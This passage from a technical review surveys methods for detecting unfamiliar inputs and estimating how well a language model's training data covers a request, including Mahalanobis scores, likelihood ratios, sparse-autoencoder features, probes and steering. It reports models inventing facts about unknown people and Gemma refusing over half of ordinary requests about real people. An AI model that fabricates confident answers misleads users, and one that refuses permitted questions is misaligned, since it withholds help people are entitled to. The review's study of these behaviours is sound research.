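T is a setting called temperature, often left at 1. The first photo has an energy of about −9 and the second about −2. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so by this score the second photo is more likely to be unfamiliar.

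Mahalanobis distance uses features, the numbers that a network computes for an input on the way to its logits. The training examples of each category form a cloud in the space of features. Someone with access to those examples first computes the centre of each cloud, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The examples themselves are no longer necessary after that. For a new input with features z, the squared distance to the nearest cloud is

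d² = the smallest value, over all categories c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Imagine a network with two features, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. If an input differs from a centre by a on the first feature and b on the second, the formula becomes (a² − 1.6ab + b²) ÷ 0.36. Put the centre of the cats at (0, 0) and that of the dogs at (6, 6):

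| Features of the input | d² from cats | d² from dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.4 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| (2, −2) | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Both inputs are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre of the cats. But cats often have two high features together and almost never one high and one low, so the second input is far stranger. If the clouds follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of cats score below 6.0, and only the first input falls under that cutoff.

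The last family uses a generative model, which learns what inputs look like and can assign any input x a likelihood, p(x). The detector flags inputs with a low likelihood. Language models are generative, and for them researchers usually report perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(each token, given the ones before it))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

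Every detector also needs a threshold, which researchers usually set so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. They then measure how many unfamiliar inputs pass too. A detector that scored inputs at random would pass 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

### Faces are easy and other skin images are hard

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested such detectors on three medical models, which are now old. One model sorted magnified images of skin growths into seven types and got 92 percent right on images from its own dataset. When given photographs of faces, it labelled every one a vascular lesion. The Mahalanobis detector separated the faces from the skin images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998.

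Results were very different on an older collection of skin images, where the model's accuracy fell to 74 percent and the detector's AUROC was 0.58. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the labels, since the older collection divides growths only into malignant and benign. The table gives the Mahalanobis results for all three models, at a threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar inputs.

| Model and its usual accuracy | Unfamiliar input | Accuracy | AUROC | Flagged |
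|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin growths, 92% | Faces | – | 0.9998 | 100% |
| | Older skin images | 74% | 0.58 | 10% |
| Lung sounds, 79% | YouTube audio | – | 0.99 | 98% |
| | Recordings from another stethoscope | 2% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Parkinson's tremor, 82% | Walking, jogging, sitting | 46% | 0.999 | 100% |
| | Healthy people imitating tremor | 27% | 0.999 | 98% |

The detector was weakest on inputs that resembled the training data, which is where a warning would be most useful. People who upload a photo of their face to a skin-cancer app can see the mistake, but they have no way of knowing that their camera or their clinic's equipment differs from what the developers used. An app that relied on this detector would have given no warning for 90 percent of the older skin images.

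The imitated tremors are an exception, since the detector caught nearly all of them. Inputs that look similar to a person may be far apart in a network's features, and developers can't tell which near inputs a detector will catch without testing it on them. The method matters too. On the older skin images, the energy score reached 0.76, and a method that compares correlations between features reached 0.81. Mahalanobis did worst of the three on those images but was close to the best almost everywhere else.

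A detector with a respectable AUROC can also be useless as a warning. The energy score separated faces from skin images with an AUROC of 0.80, but at the usual threshold it flagged no faces. At least 5 percent of the ordinary skin images had more extreme scores than any face, so a threshold lenient enough to pass most skin images also passed every face. Park and colleagues, who also tried a version of the scores on app users, concluded that near inputs were difficult for every detector in their study.

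### Detectors that measure something else

Better scoring formulas may not solve this. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, a group from New York University and Capital One argued that the standard detectors don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in the extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and maximum softmax probability measures whether the model is unsure which of its own labels to apply.

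A classifier can treat an unfamiliar input as familiar because it learns only what helps to separate its categories. Suppose a model that sorts cats from dogs has learned to identify cats by pointed shapes, because cats have pointed ears. It might then classify an airplane as a cat with high confidence because the wings are pointed. The airplane's features could also lie close to those of real cats, although nobody would confuse the two.

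Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95 percent accurate on its three categories, but nothing in its training required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. A warning about thin training data would have been correct for every dog image, since the training set contained none, but this detector would have missed most of them.

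To estimate how much of the failure a better detector could avoid, the group trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no deployed system has. The features came from four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images in a thousand categories. When tested on images it hadn't seen, even the oracle made errors on the hardest unfamiliar set, and the group calls these errors irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That is a little too strong, because the oracle could draw only straight boundaries through the features. A curved boundary might do better, and so might features from earlier layers of the network, which Park and colleagues used.

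Mahalanobis distance also fell well short of the oracle, mostly because it gives weight to features that don't help separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated them raised performance by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so choosing the right ones requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will turn up.

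Scores based on uncertainty about the label flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label fits and the model is unsure, even though the photos come from its training distribution. The scores separated such photos from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Valdenegro-Toro's trial with digits and clothing showed both problems in a milder form. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability failed to flag an average of 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

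The pattern also appears in text. BART, an older language model trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another, was 96 percent accurate on its own kind of data. In tests on sentence pairs drawn from image captions, 95 to 96 percent of the pairs passed as familiar, which is what guessing would achieve. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, 83 to 88 percent passed. Failing to flag the captions may have been harmless, because the task hadn't changed and users lost nothing by not seeing a warning if BART classified the pairs correctly.

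### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

A generative model seems to avoid all this, because p(x) directly estimates how common inputs like x were in training. Li and colleagues reject it as an OOD detector on the grounds that an input can be rare in the training data and rarer still everywhere else. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is foreign = prior odds × p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x | training distribution)

The likelihood p(x) gives only the denominator of that fraction. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones come from a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The fraction is then e^(2x − 2). For x = −3 it is about 0.0003, so if both kinds of input are equally common, x is almost certainly familiar, even though only about one familiar number in 740 is that low.

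In this example, a perfect model of the familiar numbers detects the foreign ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below zero fits the familiar numbers very badly but reaches 0.92, because it gives higher numbers a lower probability. Improving a generative model can therefore make it a worse detector. The researchers saw this with a model of ImageNet features, which detected unfamiliar images better as they made it fit the familiar ones worse.

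The objection is much weaker against a coverage warning, which has a different purpose. There is very little training data at x = −3, so a coverage warning there would be true even though an OOD alarm would be false. The same applies to another of the paper's examples, a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a good generative model will rate any particular breed of dog as 100 times less likely than any breed of cat. That is a correct estimate of how much training data there was for each breed, though it would be absurd to treat it as evidence that dogs don't belong in the dataset.

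Other objections to likelihood still apply. Its value depends on how one describes the input, so measuring squares by area instead of side length changes which ones look rare. It also depends on the level of detail, such as whether one classifies by breed or by animal. And neural networks often assign likelihoods badly. An image generator trained on ImageNet failed completely at detecting that pictures of textures were unfamiliar. It often reconstructed such pictures accurately after researchers blurred them with noise, even though it had never trained on them.

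One alternative is to estimate the whole fraction by comparing an input's likelihood under two models, one of familiar inputs and one of everything else. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this likelihood ratio as the principled method, though others had presented it as a workaround. Someone still has to decide what "everything else" looks like, and detection is less accurate if they guess wrong.

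### Proposed cures

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs raises the same difficulty. In outlier exposure, developers train a classifier to spread its probability evenly across all its labels for images from a collection of outliers. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers used in training. The training also often made the classifier's confidence too low, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 percent.

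Developers can instead add a category for "anything else". The group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network was then good at assigning bottles and cans to that category, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A more indirect remedy is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about how to sort inputs into the existing categories, so it can miss an input that belongs to none of them. Copies trained on unlimited photos of cats and dogs would all settle on the same rule for telling them apart, and could then give an airplane the same label. In the researchers' own test, which used a related statistical method on three categories, detection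 got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

Scale helps, but many unfamiliar inputs still go undetected. On the hardest unfamiliar set, maximum softmax probability missed 83 percent of images with a small network and 56 percent with the largest, which had trained on internet-scale data. The oracle's errors stayed above 5 percent even with the largest network, and every practical method did worse. Detection improved suddenly in models whose earlier training had included the same source of images that the test treated as unfamiliar. That improvement is hard to interpret because those images were not really outside the training data.

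The group advises deciding first whether detection is the goal. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants a model that still reads the scans correctly, and training the model to be unsure about anything unusual works against that. If detection is the goal, broad pretraining helps, and an "anything else" category can work where developers can predict what will fall into it, which they often can't in self-driving. The group also recommends caution with ensembles and calls for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but it doesn't supply one.

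A later audit supports their diagnosis and shows that a faulty test can make a detector look bad. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos, and the examples used to set up the detector also included them, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

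A gap like the one between the oracle and practical detectors remained after the test was corrected. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could separate the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic close to others in the training data, the AUROC was 0.88 with labelled examples and between 0.51 and 0.60 without them. Balachandran presents the two findings as complementary, because a bad test can be repaired but current methods can't overcome the limit that Li and colleagues describe.

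### When the training data is much of the web

All these tests depend on knowing what the training data left out. Dogs are plainly outside a training set of airplanes, cats and trucks. For models trained on web-scale text, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary "blurry". The data is so broad that researchers struggle to find anything that is certainly outside it. Training also has several phases, each with its own data, so a request might resemble millions of web pages but nothing in the data from later phases.

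A request can be unfamiliar in more than its text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the user's goal or some hidden assumption changes. Users also adapt their prompts to the model's answers, so the distribution of requests keeps changing.

One way around the problem is to build a small model whose training data has a known gap. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained one on simple AI-written stories that they expected to contain no typos, then gave it stories with typos. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of them recognisable concepts. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features became active than with clean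 text, and the rise was almost linear. Here the internal signal did track unfamiliarity. (Probes, which also read a model's internal activity, are a related approach.)

The link is weaker in ordinary models. The researchers put typos into 5 percent of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 67 to 51 percent. GPT-4o mini's fell from 82 to 75 percent, and was still 69 percent when three quarters of the words had typos. But the web is full of typos, so these models had surely trained on many. GPT-4o mini also lost more accuracy from typos in the first 5 percent of words than from all the later ones, which would be unexpected if accuracy simply followed the amount of unfamiliar text.

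An unfamiliar request also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-4o still answered 65 percent of questions correctly on a set of images that *OODBench* (2026) classed as out-of-distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well, but that performance can drop abruptly when the input is in another language or uses highly specialised jargon. Those cases may warrant a coverage warning, and a list of poorly covered languages might catch some of them without a detector.

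Detectors for text have improved a lot where researchers can still define what is familiar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) worked with a model trained to summarise BBC news. Earlier researchers had found that such a model often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. These articles are close to the model's training data, and a warning should catch this kind of failure.

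The standard Mahalanobis method for text averages the features of a text's tokens, which can erase what makes the text unusual. Suppose each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot separate them. AP-OOD learns which tokens to weight more heavily in each of many directions before it compares a text with the training examples. The table gives AUROCs for four kinds of unfamiliar text, ordered roughly from most to least similar to the familiar text.

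| Text to summarise | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.78 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

At the usual threshold, Mahalanobis misclassified 92 percent of the CNN and Daily Mail articles as familiar, while AP-OOD misclassified 13 percent. Perplexity, which here measures how predictable the summary was to the model that wrote it, did worse than guessing on the same articles. Stock sentences like the one about copyright may be the reason, since a model can assign a high probability to boilerplate.

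These results show that detectors can catch near inputs, but that success didn't carry over to translation. On a model trained to translate English into French, AP-OOD scored 0.96 on text about computing, 0.63 on legal text and 0.56 on a set of news sentences released with the training data. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that good results on particular datasets may not hold for unfamiliar text in general. Apart from a test on a small one, they leave large language models to future work.

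*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two detectors designed for images to larger models by treating each next token as a choice among many thousands of categories. The better detector measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. For each alternative token, it subtracts that token's logit from the chosen token's logit, then divides by the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors, the lists of numbers that convert features into logits. It then rescales the result and averages over the alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer.

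The original detectors needed the average of the training features, which is impractical to compute for such a model. The researchers replaced it with the point in feature space where the logits of all tokens are as close to equal as possible, which they can calculate from the model's weights. On commonsense questions, the better detector separated Llama-3.2-3B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for perplexity. On two sets of maths problems, it scored 0.76 on both, while perplexity scored 0.70 and 0.73.

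These figures measure how well the detector predicts wrong answers, not how well the training data covers a question. The detector's design came from work on unfamiliar inputs, but here it serves as an estimate of confidence. The paper also reports that its advantage can shrink on short factual questions, such as those in TriviaQA. Earlier studies linked errors to rare training data most clearly on this kind of question.

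A more direct approach defines "familiar" by the system's intended use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a language model on examples from that use and relies on the model's broad earlier training for knowledge of everything else. A company could use this to detect requests outside its chatbot's intended subject, but the pretraining data may include a lot or very little about what those requests cover. A tax assistant with such a detector might flag questions about both the Super Bowl and Finnish women's basketball, although the underlying model has probably seen far more text about the Super Bowl.

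## Reading familiarity from inside a language model

Some researchers look inside a language model for signs that the subject of a question is familiar. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. If activations differed reliably between names that were common in training and names that were rare, a developer could base a coverage warning on them without seeing the training text. But researchers have mostly tested whether such signals predict wrong answers, and a signal that does so estimates the model's confidence rather than how well its training data covered the subject.

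### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Suresh and colleagues used on stories with typos, rewrites a token's activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature × direction of feature)

Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the list of activations. Training adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to the original with only a few features active. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. With so few active, a person can often work out what each one stands for.

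Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used such features to study how Gemma 2 models handle the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the models for facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the researchers dropped the cases in between. They then scored every feature:

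separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that was active on 90 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.85. To find one that worked for all four types of name, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found a known-name feature by running the same search in reverse. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature activates on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

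To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Gemma's chat version normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When they raised the known-name feature, it made up an answer. The researchers chose this example, though, and across 100 questions about unknown names the same change reduced refusals only slightly. Raising the unknown-name feature had a much larger effect, increasing refusals to nearly 100 percent. The additions were about twice the size of the activations they changed, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

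Because the labels came from the model's answers, the experiment doesn't separate names that were rare in training from names that the model saw often but learned badly. A further check came closer to testing coverage by using the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. On these titles, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often. But the models presumably couldn't answer questions about those songs either, so the check still didn't separate coverage from correctness.

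Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when the model does answer. The best one in an older Gemma model separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to statements such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. *HalluSAE* selects features that favour a wrong answer over the right one, so it is designed to detect errors.

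### A default refusal in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used attribution graphs, which map how the features behind a response raise or lower one another's activity. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default for any question from a user. When Claude was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed that group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When it was asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, the group stayed active and Claude apologised instead.

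The researchers then boosted the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Other interventions didn't fit the account as well. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

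A familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. The researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name any. Karpathy's name weakly activated several known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper.

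A warning based on these features would therefore miss thin spots within well-covered subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that counting documents by subject alone has the same weakness. The Karpathy error might not come from thin data. Claude's training text may well have listed his papers, in which case the model failed to recall them.

The opposite failure is also possible. In another study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a model played a preschool student. The role raised the activation of an "I don't know" feature, and the model treated the square root of 27 as a problem for grown-ups and suggested blocks or colouring instead. Without the role, it gave the correct answer, 3√3. A coverage score based on this feature would have changed even though the training data was the same both times.

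A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tested parts of both accounts on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, before any chat training. It found no default refusal there, which suggests that later training adds the refusal to an existing ability to recognise names. The post also boosted the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin in a sentence about Batkin. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent, and at five times strength the output became incoherent. Many of those features may concern basketball itself, so boosting them could have added facts about Jordan instead of a sense of familiarity.

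The post's controls are also evidence against a compact familiarity mechanism in this model. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" in the Jordan sentence by 30 points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29. In Arabic, the model's top guess for the city of the Eiffel Tower was Dubai, at 32 percent, and boosting the Eiffel Tower's features also made Dubai a more likely answer for an invented tower.

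### Tests on newer models

A simpler method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried this on four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each name referred to, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, such as athletes and cities. The main activation results come from the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

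Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no training. It starts from the idea that recalling a familiar name might concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the neurons' activations, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

Four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a concentration of 0.58, while four equal ones have 0.25. The better of this measure and a similar one separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and the probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Famous and obscure real names were just as easy to separate, so the separation wasn't only due to the invented names looking odd.

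Recognising a name was weak evidence that the answer would be right. Even the smallest Bielik separated famous athletes from invented ones with a score of 0.95, but a strict AI judge found that it was always right about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. The small models usually identified the athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about athletes.

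Telling famous names from invented ones is easy, but a coverage warning needs a graded measure of familiarity. In a second study, Brzezinka (2026, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*) used 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly from the least to the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. The table shows probe results for the largest model in each of four families. The first column of figures is the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The other columns are AUROCs.

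| Model | Correlation with page views | Real or invented name | Wrong or right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

In the last column, Qwen3's 0.91 is based on very few cases, because the model got only 7 of 240 real names mostly right. Gemma's 0.41 is an artifact, because the judge usually counted refusals as correct. Spelling may also explain some of the success with invented names, since a classifier given only letter patterns reached 0.79. Sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings varied predicted errors more consistently, scoring between 0.76 and 0.81 on all four models.

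The first column is more relevant to coverage. The score rose much with popularity only in the Bielik and PLLuM families, which had extra training on Polish text. PLLuM allows a before-and-after comparison, because its developers started from existing models and continued training them on Polish. After that training, the correlation between score and popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This is some of the better evidence that an internal score responds to training data, but it is indirect, because page views stand in for mentions in the training text and extra Polish training also improves the answers.

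Brzezinka repeated the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models in the table that ever refused. Pushing its activations in the "unfamiliar" direction raised refusals on famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing the other way cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random pushes of the same size produced gibberish but no refusals in Polish. Without steering, Gemma refused more than half of requests about real people and 3 percent of those about cities. Its refusals seem to depend on caution about biographies as well as on familiarity, so refusals alone would be a poor warning that training data is thin.

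### Scoring the question before the answer

These methods only work on requests that contain a name, and many requests don't. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, score any question that has a definite answer, using only the question and the model's activations. They first ask the model whether it can answer accurately, yes or no. Without generating a reply, they apply softmax to only the logits for "yes" and "no" to get P(yes), the probability of "yes".

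The final layer doesn't always best separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the method repeats the calculation at every layer and for several of the last tokens. A weighted average of the results gives a score called Internal Confidence. Each weight is proportional to e^(−α × d²), where d is the distance from the last layer and the last token, and the setting α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

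For example, suppose a model had three layers, with P(yes) of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 from first to last. With α at 1, the weights would be about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72, and the score would be 0.74.

The method needs no training examples and processes the question only once, but its accuracy is modest. With the smallest model tested, Phi-3.8B, Internal Confidence separated answerable from unanswerable trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.65, the same as plain P(yes) from the last layer. The question's perplexity scored 0.62. On science questions, Internal Confidence and P(yes) both scored 0.61, and perplexity scored 0.58. Chen and colleagues report that Internal Confidence beats the alternatives overall, but the averaging didn't improve the ranking in these two tests.

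Their definition places a question inside the knowledge boundary if the model's most likely answer is correct. The score therefore estimates confidence, and a good version would be high for a sum that the model can work out even though it appears in no document. The method would not flag that the coverage was thin.

An older line of work tried to separate missing knowledge from open-ended questions. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A model may be unsure how to continue either, but more training would help only with the first. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They collected places in a text where LLaMA 7B was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. If LLaMA 65B was nearly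 certain at the same place, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If LLaMA 65B was just as unsure, they treated the text as open-ended.

A probe on the small model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, and about 0.8 on code and European Parliament proceedings. The test left out cases where the large model was only somewhat sure. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85 to 75 percent.

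They also tried a test that needs no probe or larger model. They pasted each of the small model's likely continuations in front of the original text, then checked whether the model became sure of its next token. The model should copy this hint if it lacks a fact, but not if the sentence is open-ended. The test scored up to 0.71 on LLaMA models and close to chance on Pythia.

According to Ahdritz and colleagues, the two LLaMA models had the same training data. When the 65B model was certain and the 7B model wasn't, it was probably because the larger one had retained more of that data. The probe therefore mostly detects what a small model failed to learn from its data, which is different from thin coverage. It could still complement a coverage score by ruling out cases where the model is unsure only because the question is open-ended.

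### Gaps that models share

Testing a model on every fact a user might ask about would take a lot of computation, so it would help if one model's gaps predicted another's. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The study took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and asked each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, weak if at least 25 percent were, and unknown otherwise. Between 67 and 93 percent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

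To compare two models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. Chance alone would produce much of this difference when most facts are unknown. If two models each lacked a random 80 percent of the facts, 64 percent would be unknown to both and 96 percent to at least one, an overlap of 0.67. The overlap for known facts would be only 4 ÷ 36, or 0.11. Aijaz and colleagues calculated this baseline for each pair and found that the overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the level expected by chance for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known facts. Despite the paper's title, the overlap relative to chance was therefore greater for known facts than for unknown ones.

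The large absolute overlap is still useful in practice. If a developer flagged every fact unknown to one model as unknown to a model from another family, 76 to 99 percent of the flags would be right, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than flagging every fact. Within a family, almost every fact unknown to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 was also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter one, so a list of the larger model's gaps is a good starting point for listing the smaller model's.

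Refining the map also takes little compute. When the test used one answer per fact instead of eight, 91 to 97 percent of the facts flagged as unknown were also unknown by the full test. A probe on the question alone separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.60 for the subject's popularity. The researchers estimate that running the probe first, and sampling answers only where it suggests the model knows the fact, would cut the time needed to map a 12-billion-parameter model on an eight-GPU machine from 39 hours to about 3. This estimate assumes the probe does as well on borderline facts as on the clear-cut ones they used to test it.

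Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the models share these gaps because their training data has the same gaps. That is plausible, but they didn't search the data, and they note that developers of open models routinely train on Wikipedia. Many of the unknown facts may therefore have appeared in the training text at least once, as Kusuma and colleagues found for most of the questions their model failed. The data may cover such a fact thinly, or the model may have trouble retrieving it. The map shows which questions the models get wrong, and an AI system could use it to give users an honest warning about those errors.

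### Separating coverage from correctness

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compared real training counts with an internal measurement, how well a linear formula captures the step from a subject to its answer. The researchers then trained a statistical model on OLMo to predict the counts from that measurement, and used it to estimate how often answers such as "The Beatles" appeared in the training text of GPT-J, another open model. The estimate was within a factor of ten 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for estimates from the model's own probabilities.

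These estimates of how often a term appeared in the training data reflect that data more directly than any other measure in this line of work, but they are too rough for individual requests. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The count that best predicts accuracy is how often a subject and its answer appeared together, and the method estimated this only slightly better than guessing the average would. It also needs the answer and several similar facts in advance.

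The same study includes a natural case where coverage was thin but most answers were correct. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. The linear score for these facts was low, at 44 percent, so it matched the thin coverage rather than the high accuracy. A single relation isn't enough to establish the pattern.

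An experiment could separate the two deliberately by training a small model on invented people. Some would appear in 100 sentences and others in one. Each would have a birthplace, which the model could learn only from the text, and an email address that follows from the person's name by a fixed rule. For some of the people with 100 sentences, most of the sentences that mention a birthplace would give the wrong town. The two kinds of score should then disagree on half the questions:

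| Question | Likely answer | Coverage score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, 100 consistent sentences | Right | High | High |
| Birthplace, 100 mostly misleading sentences | Wrong | High | Low |
| Email address, one sentence about the person | Right | Low | High |
| Birthplace, one sentence that omits it | Wrong | Low | Low |

Here coverage means the number of sentences about the person. Researchers would run each method on the finished model and see which column its scores matched. They should also include people described in 100 sentences that never mention a birthplace, to repeat the Karpathy case. If a method's scores stayed high for these people, it would be measuring coverage of the person and could not support a warning about the birthplace.

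Researchers could run a version of this experiment without training a new model by using OLMo, whose training text is public. They would compare right and wrong answers about facts that appear in the same number of documents, then compare rare and common facts that the model gets right. The evidence would be weaker, because rare facts also differ from common ones in other ways.

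## Getting a model to give the warning

A coverage score helps users only if something turns it into a warning, and models don't reliably give one on their own. The Bielik models, for example, almost never hedged or refused, even when their activations indicated that a name was unfamiliar. Developers can instruct or train a model to warn users.

### Anthropic's reminder about obscure facts

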